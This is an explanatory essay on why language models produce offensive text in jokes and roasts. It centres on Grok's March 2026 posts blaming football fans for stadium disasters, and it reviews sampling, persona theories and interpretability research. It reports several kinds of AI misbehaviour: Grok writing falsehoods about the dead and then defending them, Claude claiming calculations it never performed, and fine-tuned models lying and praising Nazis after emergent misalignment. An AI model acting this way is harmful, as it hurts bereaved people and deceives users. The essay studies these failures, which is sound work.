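# Why language models write offensive text in creative tasks, and whether they register that it is harmful

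## How a language model writes a joke, and what registering harm could mean

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models. People ask them for jokes, parodies, stories and roasts (comic insults), and much of what the models write is harmless. Sometimes the text is cruel or bigoted, or it would be acceptable elsewhere but is awful in the context where it appears. This text usually reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers disagree about why models write it and whether they register, in any sense, that it is harmful.

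### The Grok football posts of March 2026

In early March 2026, it became popular on the social network X to ask Grok to be "vulgar". Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X and replies publicly when a user tags it in a thread. Its antisemitic posts in July 2025 and its sexualised images of real people around the new year had already caused outrage. On Sunday 8 March, Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* described Grok's replies to the new requests.

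One reply from Grok insulted Liverpool and blamed the club's supporters for the Hillsborough disaster, the 1989 stadium crush that led to the deaths of 97 fans. The claim is false. Police at first blamed the supporters, but families campaigned against that account for decades, and in April 2016 new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. In another thread, an account with Celtic branding asked for vulgar comments about Rangers, the club's Glasgow rival, and told Grok not to hold back. The reply blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at Ibrox stadium. Manchester United reported comments about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight players. Sports Illustrated also listed the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota among the subjects. Sky News found other replies full of profanity and racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism.

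When users objected, Grok's account replied that the Liverpool post was not hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. When the exchange touched on the Crown Prosecution Service's cases against fans who mock Hillsborough in chants, Grok's account called the post a "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter". Goal's *'Sickening'* quoted a further statement, which attributed the posts to users who had asked "explicitly for vulgar roasts" and denied that Grok had initiated any harm. The same process generated both the abuse and the defence, so whether the defence is evidence of anything inside the model is a separate question.

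Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X. Sports Illustrated reported that X removed posts in response, but Goal reported that other derogatory posts stayed up. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said that the Online Safety Act, the UK law on illegal and harmful online content, covers chatbots that let users share what they generate. Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who was at Hillsborough on the day of the disaster, said that the platform was perpetuating lies with "real impact". X and xAI did not immediately comment to Reuters (*X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports*, 2026). A day later, X executive Wifredo Fernández appeared before Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee for a hearing on disinformation, and the chair raised the posts. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026),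 Fernández conceded "some unacceptable generated responses" and said that X had acted on the posts under its policies and that its engineers were looking into the cause.

No penalty for the football posts had come to light by the autumn. The communications regulator, Ofcom, knew about the posts in March, and under the Act it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But the investigation into X that it opened in January concerns sexual deepfakes. Ofcom was still weighing the evidence in that case in its update of 14 October 2026, which did not mention the football posts. In May, X had promised to review reports of illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that these commitments are separate from the Grok investigation. X met the agreed times in its first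 quarterly figures, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively it takes such material down.

### How the text comes about

Grok produced its posts the same way it produces a recipe or computer code. The model's input is one long text containing the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator), the thread so far and the user's request. Software splits this text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model uses them to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains a hundred thousand or more, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Many current models first use the same process to write out reasoning that the user may never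 see.

Suppose a model is writing a roast of a football team and has got as far as "Their defence is like a", and only three continuations have any real chance: "sieve" with probability 0.6, "revolving" (the start of "revolving door") with 0.3, and "funeral" with 0.1. The model will write "funeral" one time in ten. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the joke will then probably be about death.

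Developers can sharpen or flatten these odds with a setting they call temperature, written T. The program divides every score by T before turning the scores into probabilities. That has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one again:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the tokens)

At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2. The squares of the three probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 means taking square roots instead, which brings the probabilities closer together.

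| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sieve" | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| "revolving" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| "funeral" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

A low temperature keeps the model polite in this example only because the tasteless word was already the least likely one. Lowering the temperature favors the most likely word, whether or not it is tasteless. Suppose the user asks for something vulgar with no holding back, and this shifts the starting probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with 0.6 for "funeral". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 now raises "funeral" to about 0.82. The source of the starting probabilities therefore matters most.

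A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. The calculation behind an early word can depend on the punchline that is likely to follow, and writing a joke whose set-up fits its ending more or less requires this.

The starting probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of human text. The training program compares the model's probabilities for the next token in a passage with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more likely. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If the next token was "sieve" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51. If it was "funeral" and the model gave it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.30, and the adjustment is larger. The penalty is calculated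 the same way whether the passage comes from a coroner's report or from a forum where fans taunt each other about the dead. A model that is good at this task can therefore continue both, provided its training text contained enough of each.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on how an assistant should respond. They give it example replies to imitate, and they have people or other models rate its replies, then make the well-rated kind more probable. During this stage the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. It also learns to do what users ask and to refuse some requests, that is, to decline to write what the user asked for. These last two lessons don't conflict for most requests, but they do when a user asks for vulgar banter about a rival club. Whether the model complies or refuses then depends on what the raters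 preferred and on how closely the request resembles the examples.

The system prompt, by contrast, does not change the model itself. It is text at the start of the input, and it shifts the probabilities just as the user's words do. An instruction to be irreverent makes irreverent continuations more likely in every conversation that uses that prompt. Operators can also add separate filters that block a request before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. Sky News noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments were getting no answer and suggested that xAI might have blocked certain terms. Either a filter or a refusal learned by the model would explain the missing replies.

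So the wording of a post like the one about Hillsborough could come from at least four sources: the forum abuse in the pretraining text, the balance that post-training struck, the operator's standing instructions and the user's request. The post does not show how much each contributed.

### Why an assured tone shows neither belief nor approval

Readers tend to take a confident sentence as a sign that the writer means it. That is a fair first guess about a person, although actors and satirists are exceptions. It is much less reliable for a language model, because the tone is part of the text that the model is predicting. Football taunts seldom contain "arguably" or "according to some accounts", so a good prediction of one will seldom contain them either, and a predicted apology will sound contrite for the same reason.

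A model's probabilities are also easy to misread. After the words "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that the Earth is", a competent model correctly gives "flat" a very high probability. That number measures how well the word fits the sentence, not how likely the Earth is to be flat. Similarly, a model can give a student the finding of the 2016 inquests and later give a rival fan the old police story, because the two requests call for different kinds of text. The second answer does not show that the model lacks the information in the first.

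It is just as hard to tell from a text whether its writer approves of what it says. A novelist can write a convincing bigot, and the better the writing, the less the character sounds like someone the author dislikes. This doesn't prove that a model has no beliefs or preferences, but it does mean that a confident tone is poor evidence either way. On the weekend of the football posts, Musk wrote on X that "Only Grok speaks the truth", yet the false Hillsborough reply sounded as certain as a true one would have. Evidence of a model's beliefs or preferences has to come from elsewhere, such as its internal activity or its behaviour across many different requests.

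### Text that offends anywhere, and text that is wrong for its setting

Offensive text comes in two kinds, which differ in what it takes to recognise them. The first kind degrades people almost whenever a writer presents it as their own words, as with racist abuse of a religion's followers or a lie that blames the dead for their deaths. A historian may quote such text or a court may read it aloud, but the setting then makes clear that they are reporting it. A reader who knows some of the facts can usually recognise this kind from the words alone.

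Other text is wrong only because of its context. Nurses may enjoy a grim joke about hospital food at the end of a shift, but the same joke could be cruel in a card to a patient's widow. A roast that a retiring colleague asked for becomes bullying if someone sends it to a stranger who didn't ask for one. The words are the same each time, so recognising the problem requires information about who will read the text, what has happened to them, and whether they agreed to take part.

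The Grok posts contain both kinds. The abuse of Islam and Hinduism and the false charge against Liverpool supporters belong to the first. The setting made things worse, because users asked for banter between rival fans but the replies appeared publicly on a platform with about 570 million monthly users, where bereaved families could read them. Grok also cited the setting when it defended the Hillsborough post. It described the post as an exaggeration that a user had requested, and wrote "Different context" to distinguish it from the chants that prosecutors pursue. That would be a reasonable reply for an insult about a team's poor defending, but it is much weaker for a factual falsehood, which readers outside the joke can repeat.

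### Four senses of "registering" harm

Whether Grok registered that the Hillsborough post was harmful depends on what "register" means. The word can mean at least four things, and a model might do one of them without the others.

The least demanding sense of registering harm is encoding it, which means that the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless text. A model turns each token into long lists of numbers, and researchers search these for internal representations, patterns that correspond to a concept or feature of the text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier used to detect a concept such as harmfulness from the numbers. To apply this to Grok, someone would have to record its activity while it wrote the Hillsborough reply and an ordinary jibe about Liverpool's results, then test whether a probe could tell the two apart. The public posts contain no such record.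 Even a clear difference might not show that Grok encodes harm, because the probe may be detecting swear words or the mention of a disaster, and a harmless memorial article would mention the disaster too.

Judging harm means correctly saying, when asked, that a text is harmful. Researchers can test this from the model's answers alone, by showing it the post in a new conversation, without the request that led to it, and asking whether the post is harmful. Grok's replies to angry users don't establish that it would fail this test. One reply addressed only whether the post met the legal definition of hate speech, and a text can fall short of that definition and still do a great deal of harm. The replies also came in the middle of an argument about the post, and we don't know how the same model would have answered a neutral question from someone outside that argument.

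A model might pass both tests and still write the abuse. The third sense, acting on the judgement, requires that recognising the harm changes what the model writes. On the threads that caused the scandal, this did not happen, or not enough. Perhaps the model did not recognise the harm, or perhaps it did and the request outweighed that recognition. The requests that got no reply might have been stopped by recognition or by a list of banned words. Researchers with access to a model can partly separate these possibilities by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity and watching whether its behaviour changes. If strengthening the pattern for harm made a model tone down its reply to the Hillsborough request or decline it, that pattern would have some causal influence on the writing, whereas a probe alone can show only a correlation.

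To understand the harm, a model must also grasp why the text is wrong and treat that as a reason not to write it. In the Hillsborough case, it would have to connect the old police story, the families' long campaign and the effect of seeing the story come back as a joke. This understanding should show in new cases. The model would avoid the same lie even in polite language with no swear words, and a cruel joke about a disaster that nobody had flagged in training. It would still readily write a merciless roast of Liverpool's defending, because that doesn't make light of anyone's death. A model that simply avoided the word "Hillsborough" would pass some of these tests by accident and fail others, for example by refusing to help a pupil with an essay on the inquests. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether passing them all would amount to understanding or only a very good imitation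 of it. The handful of posts from March 2026 is not enough to settle the question for Grok.

### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for text like this. The first is that the model imitates abusive banter because it has learned which words go together, without understanding what they mean or whom they hurt. The second is that the model is playing a character with its own traits and way of speaking, so the cruelty belongs to that character. The third is that the model recognises the harm, in at least one of the weaker senses, but this recognition does not control what it writes. The fourth is that the model did what its developers and users asked of it, through its training, its system prompt and the request itself.

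These views can overlap. A company might instruct a model to play a foul-mouthed character, and the model might encode the harm in every line it writes as that character. But the views imply different outcomes when circumstances change. If the fourth view fully explains the abuse, different instructions should be enough to stop it. If the model is imitating without understanding, new instructions may fix the familiar cases but leave it just as likely to write something offensive about a tragedy its training did not cover.

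## The view that models imitate language without understanding it

By the late 1970s, some AI researchers were claiming that computers already understood a little human language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Sceptics now apply the philosophical case against that claim to chatbots. On this view, a language model that writes a cruel joke has learned how such jokes go but understands nothing about the people they hurt. There are several arguments for this view, and evidence against one may not count against another.

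### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass in a Chinese story, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by shape alone. They then pass in questions about the story, with more rules about which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that he has been given a story and questions, or that the characters he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

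Searle aimed his argument at a group of programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, though the story never says so. Searle in his room could give the same answer in Chinese without knowing that the story had a hamburger in it. He would know only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He argued that following formal rules can never be enough for understanding, because a person could follow any set of them without understanding what the symbols mean. He thought the computer had no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he had of German.

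If the hamburger story in Searle's Chinese room argument were replaced with a joke, the man in the room could write a taunt about the Hillsborough dead in perfect Chinese. A bereaved reader would be just as hurt by it, even though the man had no idea he had written a joke.

Many people answer that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He accused his opponents of simply assuming that the system understands. But his own reply assumes that nothing going on in the man could amount to understanding Chinese unless the man knew about it, which his opponents deny.

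Language models calculate with learned numbers instead of following handwritten rules, but Searle wouldn't have thought this difference mattered, because he meant his argument to cover every program. He assumes that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's, so they could be just as tactful. Even if he is right, his argument can't explain why a model writes something cruel when it could have written something kind. To explain that, a sceptic needs an account of where the model's words come from.

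### Learning from the form of language

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that text, which is what a model learns from, supplies only the forms. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly. Piantadosi and Hill, who reject the argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), describe the octopus trying to work out which object is a coconut. Its skill with the word "coconut" doesn't help, and neither does knowing which words tend to occur nearby, because it has never come across the things those words stand for either. Similarly, an octopus that listened to football fans might learn that a certain taunt goes with a certain club without ever having met anyone the taunt could hurt.

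Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, based on how likely those forms are to occur together and "without any reference to meaning".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that readers find a language model's text coherent because people interpret any text by picturing its writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer. According to the paper, the model has no picture of the reader, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The paper was about models such as GPT-3, which developers had not yet trained further on people's ratings of replies.

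"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins its account of abuse with who writes online and who gets driven off. It cites research that found several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent the threats. The abuse then remains available as training text, and its targets write less. GPT-2's training text included 63,000 documents from forums that Reddit had banned and 272,000 from unreliable news sites. Models trained on web text could produce highly toxic sentences even after a harmless opening.

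Word filters are a crude way to remove offensive text from training data. One large dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words. The filter misses contempt expressed without those words, such as calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", and removes pages where gay and transgender people use some of the words about themselves. A model's output can then end up online and in the next model's training text.

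This explains what Searle left unexplained. On this account, the Hillsborough post combined two things people had written many times, the false police story and abuse of rival fans, when a user's request made that combination likely. This explanation of how the data shaped the post is convincing, but it could be true even if the model understands what it writes. A person who grew up among abusive fans might repeat their taunts and know exactly what they meant.

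### Indifference to truth and indifference to offence

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt wrote that the bullshitter may not mean to deceive anyone about the facts, but always tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

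Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. They call speech "soft" bullshit if it shows only indifference to truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about their aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They argue that it either has no intentions, and so no intention to tell the truth, or has intentions that come from a design aimed at convincing text rather than accurate text. They argue more tentatively that it produces the hard kind, because its developers designed it to seem like a person with something to say.

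*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, a post on a Springer Nature site, calls the charge of bullshit a category error, because Frankfurt's concept applies only to a speaker who can have aims regarding truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that with suitable guardrails they need not, and that the tendency depends on how a particular model is made.

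Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that indifference to truth can vary within one model. Researchers asked the company's model, Claude, for the square root of 0.64 and found the steps it described in its internal activity. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. They described the second case as "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for the truth.

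Indifference to offence is different from indifference to truth. A flatterer may care a great deal about people's feelings and not at all about the truth, and a blunt doctor may be the reverse. A comedian who invents a mother-in-law isn't bullshitting anyone, because the audience knows that she may not exist, but the joke can still be cruel. The abuse in the Hillsborough post depended on a false charge, so the post was both untrue and offensive.

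The argument of Hicks and his colleagues also applies to offence. If a model can't care about anything, it can't care whether it hurts someone. But as they point out about truth, a rock doesn't care either. Indifference would help to explain a model's jokes if it showed in the output, so that the model wrote hurtful jokes as readily as harmless ones. Models after post-training don't show that indifference, since they refuse some requests and write milder versions of others. Fisher's point applies here too: how far a model's output takes account of offence depends on how its developers made it. Hicks and his colleagues' argument therefore gives little reason to expect one joke over another.

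### What the view predicts for a cruel joke

The strongest version of this view holds that a model learns the form of a joke but nothing about the people it hurts. On this account, the model has learned that a football taunt names a club, sets up an expectation and ends on something shameful. It can end the taunt with a disaster as easily as with a bad goalkeeper, because both appear in that position in the training text.

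Cruel output is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand what it writes, because some of the cruellest jokes come from people who know exactly what will hurt. Suppose a user asks for the most vicious line possible about a rival club, and the model mocks the club's dead. A person who did the same would be showing some grasp of what hurts people. A sceptic can reply that fans made that choice thousands of times in the training text, so the model could be imitating them.

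A better test would use an event that no fan has ever joked about, and would not ask for cruelty. Suppose someone tells a model that a ferry from a small town sank last week with a school party on board, then asks for a cheerful paragraph about the town's football team, which has lost six matches in a row. Sportswriters often describe such a team as sinking. A model that had learned only the forms of sports writing would probably use the word, because it suits the team's results and the mention of the ferry makes it even more likely. A writer who understood what had happened to the town would avoid it without being told. Using the word once could be a slip, so the test would need many cases, with different disasters and clichés. If the model kept using the clichés, that would support the sceptic's view. If it reliably avoided them, the sceptic would have to explain how it learned to do so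 from forms alone.

### Whether text alone can carry meaning

Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption behind the octopus argument that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. They hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a position philosophers call conceptual role theory. "Justice" refers to no object anyone could point at, and people understand the idea of an aphid-sized accordion, though none exists. Even "postage stamp" works without a fixed kind of referent, since a country could make its stamps out of glass or sell them only online. Something is a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery.

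Text carries a lot of information about such relations because the people who wrote it were using the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon. They also cite a finding that a model trained only on text recovered much of how people's colour concepts relate to one another. In their view, the octopus knows other parts of what "coconut" means even though it doesn't know what a coconut looks like.

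A model could learn a good deal about Hillsborough in the same way. Text connects the name with the deaths, the false accusation and the families' campaign, and it connects "grief" and "mockery" with other concepts. If meaning is conceptual role, a model that has learned these connections has part of the meaning of what it wrote. Piantadosi and Hill say that models still lack some things, including knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. Those goals and desires largely determine whether a joke is affectionate or vicious. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the related objection that even if a word's meaning lies in the inferences people draw with it, some words still have to connect with perception and action, as when someone points and says "this is a cat".

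Other philosophers accept that meaning needs a link to the world and argue that models can have one. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, start from an older puzzle about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is reference, the connection between an internal state and the thing it is about. In their view, this connection depends on the right kind of causal history, which training on human feedback can supply, and cameras or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

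If raters reward a model for factually correct answers, then how the world is, and not only how people write about it, helps to shape the model's internal states. The same might hold for harm if raters mark down a taunt because of what it would do to a bereaved family. But this link is weaker, because raters usually judge the text and imagine its effect, so training responds to their guess about the family rather than to what the family actually experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière also state that they are not arguing that models understand anything, and a model could refer to Hillsborough without grasping why people shouldn't joke about it.

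*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's argument that people should settle the question by studying what is inside the models, not by thought experiment alone.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

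One such study is relevant to jokes. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

To check, they used a more readable stand-in for the model that breaks the model's internal activity into "features". Each feature roughly matches a concept, such as rabbits, or a property, such as rhyming with "it". They traced back from the last word and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

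That was only a correlation, so the researchers changed the model's internal activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit". When they added "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself produced "jaguar". Across a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers had added in 70% of cases.

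The changes also affected the words before the rhyme, replacing "like a starving" with "a powerful". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of effect to distinguish planning from improvising. Its definition of planning requires that the model represent the future word early and that this representation influence the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where changing the activity redirects it.

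Later experiments on other models gave mixed results:

| Study | Models | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *What's the plan?* (2026) | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | After a line ending in "brick", steering at the line break turned endings such as "trick" into "core" and changed the words before them |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) | Qwen-3, several sizes | Planning increased with size on other tasks, but the models used little of it in couplets |
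| *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) | Small open models | Across 8,640 lines, changes at the line break did not redirect the rhyme, but the same changes just before the rhyme word did |

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Planning or Improvisation?* suggests that planning of this kind may appear only above some size between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also notes that Anthropic's team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it studied. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts. Good rhymes don't prove planning either, as the Qwen-3 result shows, since models with 8 billion parameters managed at least a matching vowel in over 70% of couplets. So some models plan some rhymes, but a reader can't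 tell from the poem which rhymes were planned.

A punchline, like a rhyme, depends on the words before it to set it up. If a model plans punchlines the way it plans rhymes, it may choose the tasteless word in a roast in advance rather than by chance at the last moment. It may have selected "funeral" before it wrote "Their defence", and then written the line to lead to that word. Suppressing "funeral" might only bring up the next candidate, as "habit" replaced "rabbit", and that could be "coffin". But these experiments did not test jokes, and punchlines are harder to study than rhymes because they have no fixed position or required sound.

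The finding is evidence against the word "haphazardly" in the parrots paper, but it is weaker evidence that models understand what they write. Piantadosi and Hill guessed in 2022 that models plan implicitly and that this planning probably includes some evaluation of their words' effects. The couplets support the guess about planning. But the plan Anthropic found concerned a word's sound and its fit with the topic, and a model could plan "funeral" that way without representing how the word would affect a mourner.

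### What the sceptic can still hold

In 2021, Bender and colleagues argued that models did well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, and that their scores fell when researchers removed the cues. It is much harder to argue from such failures now. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so their training text contained no proof to copy. When a computer program checks every step of a proof, the proof's coherence doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation.

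A sceptic can answer that a model can get further on form alone in mathematics than in any other subject. A proof is valid because of how its statements relate to one another, and a checker can test a model's attempts as often as needed. No checker can do that for a joke in a card to a widow. Whether the joke hurts her depends on what she has been through and who sent it, and people disagree about such cases even when they know all the facts. A model, like some people, might therefore be excellent at proofs but poor at judging whether a joke will hurt someone.

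The proofs don't affect Searle's argument, since he held that no program is enough for understanding, however good its answers. His argument would apply equally to a model that never wrote a cruel word, so it does little to explain one that does. A more useful objection comes from a more modest sceptic, who grants that models have learned a great deal about how words relate, and even that they plan, but holds that they have learned much less about suffering, because people leave much of what they know about grief out of what they write. The ferry test could directly show this claim to be false. Evidence that a model's internal activity [separates harmful text from harmless text] would also count against it, but only if the difference depended on the harm itself and not on the swear words.

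## The view that the offensive text belongs to a character the model plays

Some researchers argue that a language model writes every line as some character, so an insult in a roast belongs to the roaster it is playing. On this view, the model could represent a good deal about grief and still write a character who mocks it. Sceptics instead explain a cruel joke by what the model fails to understand.

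### Simulators and the characters they run

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It compares a model that has learned only to predict text with the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student. The essay likewise calls the model a "simulator", which determines how any text is likely to continue, and calls the characters in the text "simulacra", which can have aims and opinions. The model would just as readily continue a character with the opposite aims, so janus argued that it doesn't share its characters' aims. The essay uses the phrase "roleplay sans player" because janus also saw no evidence of an underlying actor who wants to play the roles.

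People should therefore be careful about judging what a model is like in general from its reply to one prompt. A vicious reply shows only that the model can produce a vicious character under those conditions.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compared a chatbot to an improviser because it doesn't settle on a part in advance. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot and tells it to think of an object. The chatbot may give consistent answers without having chosen one. If the user asks what the object is and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues similarly think of the chatbot's character as a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

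They also discussed users who get chatbots to write threats or abuse. They argued that this shows that a model trained on all kinds of human behaviour can support "disagreeable" characters, but that it doesn't expose a true self with its own agenda. With a chatbot, they wrote, "it is role-play all the way down". However, they were mainly describing models before post-training, and said it was unclear how post-training affects this account.

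### The assistant as one character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this view to chatbots after post-training. It argues that a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, because predicting what a person or fictional character will write requires tracking what they believe and want. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the assistant, including its preferences and sense of humour, and users mostly interact with that character.

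Some of the evidence for this view comes from models' internal activity. Lu and colleagues found a direction in this activity that they called the Assistant Axis. The assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers steered models toward the other end, the models seemed to "forget" that they were AI assistants. The axis existed before post-training. Certain conversations, including emotional ones, also moved models away from the assistant's end, and their replies became less like an assistant's.

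If this view is right, the question "Did Grok know that the Hillsborough post was harmful?" could be about the character, the assistant or the underlying model. The character is a foul-mouthed rival fan, and it is unclear from the post whether he believes the old police story or knows it is false and enjoys repeating it. If the question is about the assistant, it concerns how Grok would judge the post in an ordinary conversation, and if it is about the model, it concerns what the model's internal activity encoded while it wrote the post.

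### From a request to a villain

Before the user types anything, post-training and the system prompt normally make the assistant the most likely speaker. The request then changes how likely each speaker is. "Roast my brother's cooking" fits a helpful assistant with a sense of humour, or a comedian. A demand for something vulgar and unrestrained about a rival club fits an abusive fan better, especially in a thread where fans are already trading insults.

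The reply itself changes the odds again. Probability theory has a rule for this kind of updating:

P(character, given the text) = P(character) × P(text, given the character) ÷ (the sum of that product over all the characters)

Suppose that after the request three characters are possible, and that the model then writes a coarse opening sentence.

| Character | Probability before the sentence | Chance that this character would write it | Probability after the sentence |
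| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful assistant | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Friendly comedian | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Abusive fan | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

One sentence, sampled partly by chance, has made the abusive fan the most likely speaker. More sentences in the same style would make him more likely still, and so would encouragement from the user. In Shanahan and colleagues' account, this is how a conversation can override the short description of the assistant that came before it. The formula describes how the model's behaviour would shift, but it doesn't require the model to contain a list of characters with numbers beside them. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents the characters at all.

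The assistant could also keep its own traits and write the villain's lines as an author does. Its own limits should then still apply, so the villain might be vile to other characters but would not lie about real people who died. If the villain's traits have replaced the assistant's, only the villain's limits remain. A single reply can look the same in both cases, but a user could test for the difference by interrupting with a sincere question and seeing whether the villain answers it.

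### Bad code and bad characters

The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment on code rather than jokes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply containing insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't disclose. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad training to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

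Marks and colleagues explain why a model trained on code with security holes also behaves harmfully in other ways. A malicious person might slip such holes into someone's code, and malicious people do other harmful things too. Training on the code, they argue, makes the assistant more like that person.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first produced the same effect by training the model on bad advice in eight other fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using 2.1 million features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in ordinary web text on quotations from morally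 questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the retrained versions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Training on misaligned examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Roasts need sarcasm, so if sarcastic and malicious characters share features, asking for a roast might also bring out some malice. This is only a conjecture, but steering could test it.

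### What changes when someone asked for it

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, changing only the users' requests so that they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

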